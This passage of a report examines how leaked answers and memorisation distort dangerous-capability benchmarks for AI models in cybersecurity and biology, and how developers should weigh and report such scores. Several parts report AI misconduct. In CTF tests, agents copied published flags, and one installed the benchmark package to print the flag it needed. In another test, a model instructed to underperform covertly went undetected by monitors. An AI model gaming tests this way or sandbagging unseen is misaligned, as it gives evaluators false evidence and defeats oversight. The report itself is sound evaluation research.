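DeepSeek's 30-point gap probably arose because PortBench is harder for weaker models. Memorisation of public solutions is a less likely explanation, since GPT-5.4 mini has a slightly larger gap. DeepSeek also did poorly on a test that CAISI built from old CTF challenges, scoring an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Those challenges came from a teaching platform, so secrecy can't be the whole reason for DeepSeek's lower standing in CAISI's tests.

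CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The developer's own results put it level with models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. This makes its lower estimate more credible but doesn't explain why the developer's figures were higher. The same caution applies to GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

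### Writing new items

New questions also reveal some leakage that rewording an old test would miss. In Xiao and Cheng's data, comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions showed no sign of leakage in models trained on paraphrased test questions. But those models scored about 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly generated questions of the same kind.

In biology, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to LAB-Bench that replaces most of its questions and has more than 1,900 tasks. As in LAB-Bench, the 125 protocol questions contain planted errors, but some experts supplied their own unpublished protocols, so a model could not have memorised the correct versions of those. For the database questions, the researchers chose obscure entries that a model would have to look up.

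Models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on the new questions than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. This is poor evidence that the old questions had leaked, because Laurent and colleagues designed the new ones to be harder. They removed the answer options and, for many tasks, made the model find the relevant document itself. They also released the new tasks publicly online, so future models may train on them.

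The security company Irregular writes most of its challenges itself because models tend to memorise solutions to open datasets. Irregular reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models had improved greatly on complex private challenges they had almost never solved before. A writeup can't explain this improvement if the challenges stayed private, but outsiders have to trust Irregular that they did, and about how hard the challenges are.

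New challenges can be based on real attacks, as in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*. The designers study the attacker's decision at each point and draw an attack tree, a diagram of the possible steps and what each one requires. They then build a new network that requires similar decisions. A model may know published accounts of the original attack, but the machines and services are new, so the model can't succeed by repeating the old commands.

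### CTFusion: old challenges and live ones

Live competitions supply new challenges that the evaluator doesn't have to write. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online competitions on CTFtime between January and August 2025. Players usually publish their solutions after the event, and until they do, an agent has no writeup to remember or look up, even with web access.

Entering several agents in one competition under separate accounts would fill the scoreboard with extra teams, while a shared account would show each agent which challenges the others had solved. Lee and colleagues' software, CTFusion, sits between the agents and the competition server. It keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the organisers see a single team.

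The researchers tested three models, each with two agent programs called EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. They entered five events in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. The published percentages imply a total of 176 live challenges, which the researchers compared with 180 old ones from NYU CTF Bench.

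| Model | Agent program | Old challenges solved | Live challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| All six combinations | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every combination did about twice as well or better on the old challenges. In SekaiCTF, only one of the six solved enough to earn a place, and it came 651st of the 1,054 teams that solved anything.

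#### Were the live challenges harder?

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of leaked solutions from that of a difference in difficulty. They compared difficulty only by the weights CTFtime assigns to whole events, which average 31.6 for the old competitions and 39.6 for the live ones. They consider these averages broadly comparable, but the live events were harder by this measure.

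The weights are also a poor measure of difficulty. According to CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year*, they depend partly on how well an event is organised and which teams take part. CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?* explains that teams usually vote on them, and that the vote can't exceed 25 for a new event or one whose weight was below 25. Three of the five live events have weights just under 25, so the limit may have kept their weights from reflecting how hard they were.

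The researchers used a weight of 55 for SekaiCTF. A CTFtime voting page that appears to be for the same event lists a final weight of 79.25 and a maximum vote of 82.5. That maximum is one and a half times 55, which suggests that 55 was the previous year's weight. Using 79.25 instead would raise the live average to 44.5. Several voters called the challenges hard, but others rewarded their quality, and some marked the event down because one challenge was unsolvable.

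The weights therefore don't show whether recall or difficulty explains the gap. A stronger design would have matched individual challenges on difficulty, for example by the share of human teams that solved each one.

#### Web search and the instruction to forget

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin every old challenge with a search. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves in 540 model-challenge pairs. The challenges were the same both times, so differences in difficulty can't explain the rise.

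In the logs, the researchers found 71 attempts to use a published solution. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a writeup in the other eight. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed. The 71 attempts account for the whole increase of 62 if most of them led to passes that the agent would otherwise have missed. The researchers required a search at the start, so the agents probably found more solutions than they would have if searching had been optional.

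Some searches were harmless. On a 2023 challenge called target_practice, the agent looked up common CTF techniques, read an introductory guide and then found the weakness in the program itself. The version of the agent without web search also solved it.

GPT-4.1 went from 26 solves to 17, and Gemini from 23 to 18, when told not to use "pre-trained knowledge". The combined drop, from 49 to 35 out of 360, is small enough to be chance if the attempts are independent. Comparing results on individual challenges could give a clearer answer, because the agents attempted the same ones under both prompts. If 20 challenges had gone from solved to unsolved and only six the other way, for example, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the published totals don't show how many changed in each direction.

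#### Old models in an unchanged order

By the time Lee and colleagues presented the study in 2026, the models it tested were well behind the leading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available for the test of the instruction. As with CyberGym, the gap could be larger or smaller for newer models.

GPT-4.1 came first on both the old and the live challenges, followed by Gemini and then Claude. The matching order is weak evidence that leakage doesn't change rankings. Three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six, and on the live challenges they solved 26, 22 and 18 of 352, so a few lucky solves could have changed the order.

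Xiao and Cheng have better evidence from 47 public models. When they ranked the models by their scores on paraphrased questions instead of the originals, no model moved more than three places. But a model trained on the leaked questions of one mathematics test fell 17 places on that test. Leakage can therefore change a ranking if one developer's model has seen much more of the test than the others have. The study used older models and general benchmarks, and nobody has done a similar analysis of hacking tests on a comparable scale.

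### Human teams on the same challenges

Live competitions also let evaluators compare a model with human teams attempting the same challenges at the same time, without having to match old and new challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) gives results from NeuroGrid, the Hack The Box event of November 2025. About 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams.

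The AI teams' advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges and smaller on the hardest ones, and they failed three challenges entirely. Across all teams, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69. People supervised the agents, so these figures don't measure what a model can do alone. The comparison also depends on who enters, because a beginner without AI counts as a human-only team.

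유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division of the Codegate 2026 finals in Seoul in July. The Canadian competition HFCTF used separate AI and no-AI scoreboards in 2026 to keep AI-assisted scores apart from human ones. dax (2026) gives the organisers' account in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*. Separate scoreboards would also protect first-solve times as a human baseline, provided teams on the no-AI board don't use AI.

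A live competition happens only once, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough before the competitions ended to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Players then publish writeups, so evaluators who test newer models on the same challenges still face the problem of leaked solutions.

### Real systems with no known solution

Even in a live competition, the organisers know a solution, but an up-to-date phone or database may have no known way in, and so no solution to leak. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses such systems in repeatable challenges, each with a fixed system, goal and starting point. In one, the model starts from an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to extract a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular plants no vulnerability and gives no hint about where to look. The model proves success by recovering a hidden flag.

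Nobody can know beforehand how hard such a challenge is, or even whether it has a solution. Irregular therefore labels each one with a predicted difficulty of easy, medium, hard or elite. To make the prediction, Irregular takes into account the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how closely experts have examined the system, how often people have found flaws in it, and how many steps an attack will probably need.

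After the test, Irregular checks the predictions against the models' results, so those results help set the scale on which it measures the models. This is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but it is weaker evidence of how a human expert would have done. Irregular also relies on results across the whole set, because any single prediction may be wrong.

A model that makes real progress without reaching the goal still counts as a failure in a pass rate. Irregular places markers in the system to detect such progress. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to detect which other apps are installed, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's protections. Experts then judge how much of an attack the model built.

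The challenges lose their secrecy as people discover and publish flaws. A task that required a new discovery in June may require only a web search in September. Irregular therefore records each version of the test as a dated snapshot, with the exact software versions, goals and scoring rules. The same snapshot may still become easier over time, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains, so comparing two models on it is fair only if both attempt it at the same time. Some challenges deliberately use old software with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they test a different skill.

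In the first runs, models solved some challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems. One model combined several flaws to reach private information on a phone. These are strong individual results because no writeup existed, but Irregular's announcement gives only examples, not success rates. Irregular says it will publish a detailed report later. It is reporting the flaws to the companies responsible, and outsiders will be able to confirm at least that part of the evidence once the companies have fixed and disclosed them.

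### What secrecy costs

Good new items take a lot of work. Patel and colleagues spent an average of 11 person-hours on each GIM problem, or about 9,000 hours in total. Tests on real software also need working servers and attacks to verify the tests. *BountyBench* (2025) describes adding new vulnerabilities from real systems as highly labour-intensive. Many private sets are therefore small. With 15 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±25 percentage points, so a small private test may create more uncertainty than the leakage it prevents would have.

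Other researchers can't repeat a withheld test, so they have to take the holder's word that the tasks are fair, the grading works and nobody has leaked the answers. CAISI made its DeepSeek results easier to trust by choosing its tests in advance and by reproducing the developer's own score on a public science test to rule out errors in its set-up. It has also promised a full description of PortBench, but the original evaluation included only a one-sentence summary.

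Withheld questions also become less secret each time somebody uses them. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send every question there. Patel and colleagues rely on agreements that forbid the companies from training on this data. CAISI avoided the problem with DeepSeek V4 by running the model, whose weights are public, on rented hardware. Evaluators can't do this with closed models unless the developer makes a special arrangement.

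Withheld questions can also leak through people who help with a test. For a human comparison, Patel and colleagues had a staffing firm recruit 246 participants, gave each of them 20 problems, and let them use any tools, including AI models. The answers the researchers kept covered all 820 problems, including the 205 withheld ones. There is no sign that any withheld problems leaked, but the researchers' agreements with model providers may not have covered the participants' own accounts. CAISI uses one set of reasoning problems that it describes as "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen them. The Virology Capabilities Test is in a similar position because several developers hold copies.

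Withholding questions can also prevent misuse. A question about a weapons-related procedure, published with an expert-checked answer, could help someone carry out the procedure. WMDP withheld 122 biology questions for this reason. In hacking, publishing an unfixed vulnerability poses the same problem. Keeping such items secret would be justified even if no model ever trained on public text.

### What openness offers

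Most hacking puzzles and routine laboratory questions are not dangerous in themselves, and there is a strong case for publishing them. Outsiders find faults that the authors missed. The developers of the public CVE-Bench released a new version that closes loopholes in its grading, and CAISI plans to adopt these fixes in its internal version. Because NYU CTF Bench is public, Lee and colleagues were able to identify 26 challenges with missing files, broken set-ups or other irregularities, and to restore 11 of them.

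Open tests also let universities and small companies measure models without asking a developer or government institute for access, and let critics rerun disputed results. Irregular, which sells private tests, still considers older benchmarks useful for comparing smaller models, measuring specific skills and checking that a new model has not become worse.

An evaluator can combine public and withheld questions by publishing a random part of a set and withholding the rest, as long as the withheld part is large enough to reveal a gap between scores on the two parts. Using several tests also helps. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, used both public and private benchmarks to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. Because two institutes were involved, readers don't have to trust a single institute's account of the results.

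The holder of withheld questions can publish harmless examples of the same type and a hash of the full set before testing begins. If the holder later shows the set to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it. The auditor would still have to judge whether the questions were any good.

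## How much a score with leaked answers should count in a risk decision

A developer may have to choose safeguards for a model before anyone knows how many of the answers to its tests have leaked. OpenAI was in this position in February 2025 with deep research, an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes reports. During a test, the agent could find the answers online.

### The deep research assessment

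OpenAI warned in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that a model able to browse the web could retrieve an answer key, a grading rubric or the accepted fix for a software bug. The answers now had to be absent from the public internet as well as from the training data.

OpenAI described some of its tests as "100% held-out from the internet". It wasn't worried about browsing on these tests because its own staff or a contractor had written them and nobody had published them. Other tests had some exposure because they had appeared before or used tasks from an open-source repository. Several biology tests had public questions or source protocols, including WMDP, BioLP-bench and the short-answer version of ProtocolQA.

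CTF attempts were harder to sort. If the model opened a published solution and copied the flag, the attempt was clearly contaminated. But a model could also come across part of a writeup or a challenge's source code without looking for a solution, or look for a solution and find only writeups of other challenges. OpenAI didn't regard the second case as contamination, but Dreadnode's stricter 2026 audit would have counted the search as cheating.

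OpenAI was working on ways to block sites with answers and to estimate how much browsing had affected the exposed tests. For the cyber rating, it simply left the contaminated attempts in its most generous estimate, and deep research still fell below the threshold for High risk. OpenAI rated it Medium, the first model to get that rating from the company in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High rating would have blocked the release.

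This reasoning also covers leakage that OpenAI could not see. If the model had solved some challenges from memory, the generous estimate included those passes too, and removing them could only have lowered it. However, the estimate could still have been too low for reasons other than leakage. OpenAI called its test results a lower bound on what the model could do, since the model might have scored higher with better prompting, further training or longer attempts.

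The company could not settle the matter this way in biology, because several tests suggested that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have meant a High rating. When a score is that close to the threshold, whether leaked answers contributed to it matters a great deal.

### What OpenAI does in its 2026 reports

For GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, OpenAI still used publicly available CTF challenges, and its description of the test doesn't mention writeups. It chose only challenges that required at least two linked steps and that a model could not solve by copying a textbook example. These criteria exclude some easy recall, but a writeup would explain all the steps. OpenAI regarded excellent results on its three cyber tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. It treated the model as High anyway, because its results closely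 matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was already rated High. In July, OpenAI also rated its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

By September, the CTF test and CVE-Bench had become too easy for models, and OpenAI replaced them with ExploitBench and several other tests. ExploitBench gives a model the description and patch of a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and the model tries to attack the unpatched version. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the test's 41 flaws. OpenAI thought exposure to old vulnerabilities might have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw by its CVE number and used that one to run its own code on the target.

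OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version, down from 100% on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5%.

The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure leakage, because the original score combines progress from five attempts and gives credit for partial success, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running arbitrary code. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. But Astra could not have memorised exploits for the newer flaws, so its 39% is better evidence of skill than its 100% on the old ones. The new test also separates the two models more clearly, because Astra had reached the maximum score on the original.

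For the Critical rating, OpenAI also had Astra attack a current browser and operating system using unpublished flaws. Experts supervised the attempts for safety but gave the model no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

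Tests without published solutions can still give mixed results. Irregular tested Astra on 226 of its FrontierCyber challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to.

### Why a pass and a fail count differently

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and gives it one task that requires this ability. Without a leak, a model with the ability solves the task 80% of the time, and a model without it never does. If the solution has leaked, a model that would otherwise fail has a 30% chance of passing by recalling the solution, whether or not it has the ability.

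In a group of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability and 700 would not. Without a leak, 240 of the 300 able models would pass and 60 would fail, and all 700 others would fail. With a leak, 18 of those 60 able models and 210 of the 700 others would pass by recalling the leaked answers.

| | Models that pass | Able, among those that pass | Models that fail | Able, among those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
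| No leak | 240 | 240 (100%) | 760 | 60 (8%) |
| Leaked solution | 468 | 258 (55%) | 532 | 42 (8%) |

A pass proves that a model has the ability if the answers haven't leaked, but raises the probability that it does from 30% to only 55% if they have. A fail lowers that probability from 30% to 8% in both cases. Recalling leaked answers turns the same share of failures into passes among able and unable models, so the mix of the two among the remaining failures doesn't change.

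Passing a test with leaked answers is still evidence of ability, because able models pass more often than others. This evidence weakens as recall becomes more likely. If recall turned 60% of failures into passes, a model that passed would have a 40% chance of having the ability. If recall turned all failures into passes, every model would pass, and the evaluator's estimate would be the same 30% as before the test.

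Whether 55% is high enough to require safeguards depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a model with the ability without safeguards is ten times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a model without it. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the probability of the ability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The evaluator's initial estimate of 30% is already well above that, so a pass doesn't change the decision, whether or not the answers leaked. A fail lowers the probability to 8%, which is just low enough to release the model without the extra safeguards.

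Under these assumptions, the leak mostly leads to unnecessary caution. Another 210 harmless models pass the test and get unneeded safeguards, while the number of capable models that fail and are released without safeguards falls from 60 to 42. If needless safeguards did as much harm as missing ones, safeguards would be justified only above a 50% chance that the model is capable. A pass on the leaked test would then barely justify them, and the evaluator would have a strong reason to run a cleaner test.

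Ho and Berg reached a similar view of biology benchmarks in 2025, for a reason unrelated to leakage. They considered a poor result a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good result "highly ambiguous", because a benchmark leaves out so much of the difficulty of real work. Even a high score without leaked answers therefore doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

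### When a low score does not rule out the danger

The calculation assumes that recall helps able and unable models equally. If recall turned 10% of able models' failures and 50% of unable models' failures into passes, a model that failed would still have a 13% chance of having the ability, and the developer in the example would have to add safeguards. On tests with many steps, recall is more likely to help able models more, because a model needs some skill to carry out a remembered attack. If recall turned 50% of able models' failures and 10% of unable models' failures into passes, a model that failed would have only a 4.5% chance of having the ability.

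The example also has only one task, but evaluators can't assume that a longer test would make up for leakage, because models can memorise a whole answer file at once. If there is a 30% chance that a model has done so for a ten-task test, and it otherwise remembers nothing, then passing all ten tasks implies only a 35% probability that it has the ability. If the model instead had a separate 30% chance of remembering each solution, ten passes would be almost certain proof of ability, because a model without the ability would hardly ever remember all ten.

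Refusals are a bigger problem for a low score. Suppose every model in the example refuses half the time and the evaluator records each refusal as a fail. A model that fails then has a 22% chance of having the ability, instead of 8%, because many able models fail without trying.

OpenAI handles this by also calculating each biology score with every refusal counted as a success. This gives an upper limit, much like its generous estimate for deep research. The September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice can matter:

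| Test | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra is below the threshold with one method and above it with the other. OpenAI used the higher figures, concluded that Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. It attributed most of the large jumps in these scores to safety training that made Astra refuse more often, rather than to greater ability. A refusal-adjusted score, like a score with leaked answers, can therefore rise without the model becoming more capable.

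A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, OpenAI's monitors failed to catch it. The test was artificial, and OpenAI found Astra better at respecting restrictions than its predecessor, but a developer that relies on a low score still assumes that the model tried.

Weak prompting, too few attempts or missing tools can also lower a score. OpenAI ran the cyber tests of GPT-5.5 Instant with the model set to reason for longer than it does in the released product, so that the scores would reflect its maximum ability.

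Leakage can lower a score if the evaluator penalises it. ExploitGym counts an attack only if a judge model confirms that it used the intended flaw. Under that rule, Astra's attack through the flaw it recalled would have counted as a failure, even though the attack gave the model control of the target. Recording every looked-up solution as a failure can also lower the score. An evaluator who wants to use a low score as reassurance has to count the contaminated passes.

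### Whether recall is itself a danger

An attacker who wants to break into a computer doesn't care whether the model invented the method or remembered it, though this report has so far treated recall as an error to correct. Astra recalled an old V8 flaw and used it to run its own code on the target, and it could do the same to any real user whose browser still had that flaw.

Recall would not have helped against an up-to-date browser, where both the assigned flaw and the recalled one have been fixed. OpenAI analyzed past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out a whole attack towards a goal, and working reliably enough to do damage on a large scale or avoid discovery. Remembering an exploit gives a model part of the first skill and little of the other two.

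The argument for counting recall in biology is that a novice may not be able to find or combine public information. If SecureBio is right that models answer its virology questions by drawing on scattered texts, a model that assembles the pieces for a novice is useful even though it discovers nothing. But a model adds little when it repeats an answer that a short web search would find, an objection Ho and Berg raised about ProtocolQA.

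How much a score with leaked answers should count depends on the decision. Reciting old exploits should not count towards OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, which requires finding new flaws or devising new kinds of attack. Its High level includes automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which can cover known flaws that many organisations have not fixed. A recalled exploit is relevant there if the model can also use it. The biology level concerned with help for novices depends on how much better a novice does with the model than without it, which a benchmark that tests the model alone can't measure.

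### A trial with novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured this difference directly in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them tasks from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The control group could use the web but no language models, and had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as well as an AI research tool that searches the web.

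Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They typically did one coding task each and stayed in one condition. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones), since accuracy rose about 3.5 times.

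| Test | Web only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, the AI group also scored higher than experts who had web access. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were.

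#### How the control group subtracts what is public

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and novices with a search engine answer 30 correctly because the answers are easy to find. Novices with an AI model answer 55, and the model on its own answers 60. The model therefore helps novices answer 25 more questions than they could with a search engine. Its own score of 60 overstates the danger, because novices could have found many of those answers without it.

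When a trial compares novices using web search with novices using an AI model, an answer on the first page of search results gives neither group an advantage, because both can find it. If the answer is spread over three obscure documents, only the AI group is likely to get it. The result includes that advantage even if the model is recalling every word, and it should, because a novice would not otherwise have had that help.

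OpenAI uses a similar subtraction in one of its newer biology tests, which asks a model to predict how 411 small changes to a human protein affect its function. The laboratory measurements were unpublished, but OpenAI expected some of the changes to be familiar from earlier research. It therefore gave the model the results for about half the changes, including the well-studied ones, and scored only its predictions for the rest. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction, which is below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60.

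The Long-Form Virology result in the novice trial suggests that much of the models' help may lie in finding the right text. The researchers gave both groups the published paper that the task was based on, and the AI group did no better than the control group. Zhang and colleagues think the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, the models' advantage on other tasks would have come largely from bringing public knowledge together. But this is only one benchmark, and the researchers also report that they accidentally left out part of the instructions and that some models refused to help.

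A control group doesn't correct for answers a model has memorised. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. But asking participants not to look doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training. If the models had memorised any of these answers, the AI group had an advantage over the control group that wouldn't help a real attacker. The results on the private tests, including the first two in the table, are more trustworthy in this respect.

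The trial has other limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, and everyone knew which condition they were in. All the work was on a computer, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could carry out the same procedures in a laboratory. The models alone often outscored the people using them, so the participants weren't getting all the help the models could give. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025. A repeat with current models and better-trained users could well find a larger effect.

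The same design would have helped settle Rohlf's objection to the GPT-4 experiment on one-day vulnerabilities. A control group of novices with the same vulnerability descriptions and a search engine would have shown how much the agent added.

### How to report a leaked score

Most evaluators can't run a trial with people for every model, so they have to decide how to present a benchmark score that includes leaked tasks. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 60 of them leaked. It passes 48 of the leaked tasks and 16 of the 40 clean ones.

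| Treatment of the leaked tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them in full | 64% |
| Count them at half weight | 57% |
| Drop them | 40% |
| Keep them, but count every pass as a failure | 16% |

Dropping the leaked tasks gives the best estimate of unaided ability if the leaked and unleaked tasks are equally hard. But it leaves only 40 tasks, which widens the 95% interval from about ±9 percentage points to ±15. If the leaked tasks were harder, as they apparently were in AICrypto, the remaining score will be too high. The evaluator also has to know which tasks leaked, and only the developer can say whether the answers were in the training data.

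Giving leaked tasks less weight keeps more of the data than dropping them, but no single weight is right. In the example with 1,000 models, a fail on a leaked task was just as informative as a fail on a clean one, but a pass was much less informative. Half weight therefore counts fails too little, and it may count passes too much or too little, depending on how likely the model is to have recalled the answer. Weighting tasks by first-solve time doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for difficulty and not for leakage.

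Counting every leaked pass as a failure gives a lower limit on the model's unaided solve rate. A clean solve rate also gives a lower limit, by counting passes with signs of cheating in the trace as failures. A lower limit shows what a model has certainly done without help, but a developer that used the 16% to justify releasing a model would be assuming that none of the 48 leaked passes was genuine.

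Reporting both the full score and the score without leaked tasks (the clean score) is most useful, because each supports a different conclusion. If the developer's danger threshold is 70%, even the full score of 64% is below it, which is the argument OpenAI made for deep research. If the threshold is 20%, the clean score of 40% is above it, and leakage can't explain that. If the threshold is 50%, it falls between the two scores, and the developer needs new tasks or has to apply the safeguards as a precaution.

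This only works if the developer sets the threshold before it sees the scores and publishes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. One of the standard's sample texts treats a score below 60% as strong evidence against the ability, but a higher score as only some evidence for it.

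Several of the 28 criteria in STREAM's summary checklist bear on leaked answers, though none is specifically about them. A developer that runs only some of a test's questions should give the original number and explain how it chose the ones it ran, which would cover dropping leaked questions. Developers should also report results under alternative test conditions, and scores with and without web access would fit there. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and include that body's confirmation in the report.

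STREAM is voluntary. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a badly leaked test by describing the test fully. McCaslin and colleagues note that tests for dangerous abilities are also a key part of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which didn't exist when they came out. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of the prompts and tools, or specific conditions under which its conclusion would be wrong. Without those conditions, an outsider can't tell whether removing the leaked items would have changed the developer's decision.

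Missing details can also lead readers to mistake an effect of the test method for a fact about the models. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on the virology questions, which might suggest no improvement. But OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question. When SecureBio required the models to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

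Developers may worry that publishing example questions would leak the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing just one, with dangerous details removed if necessary. On a private test such as Anthropic's set of 33 questions about biological weapons, one example would expose 3% of the questions and let readers see whether the answers are facts that a search engine could supply.
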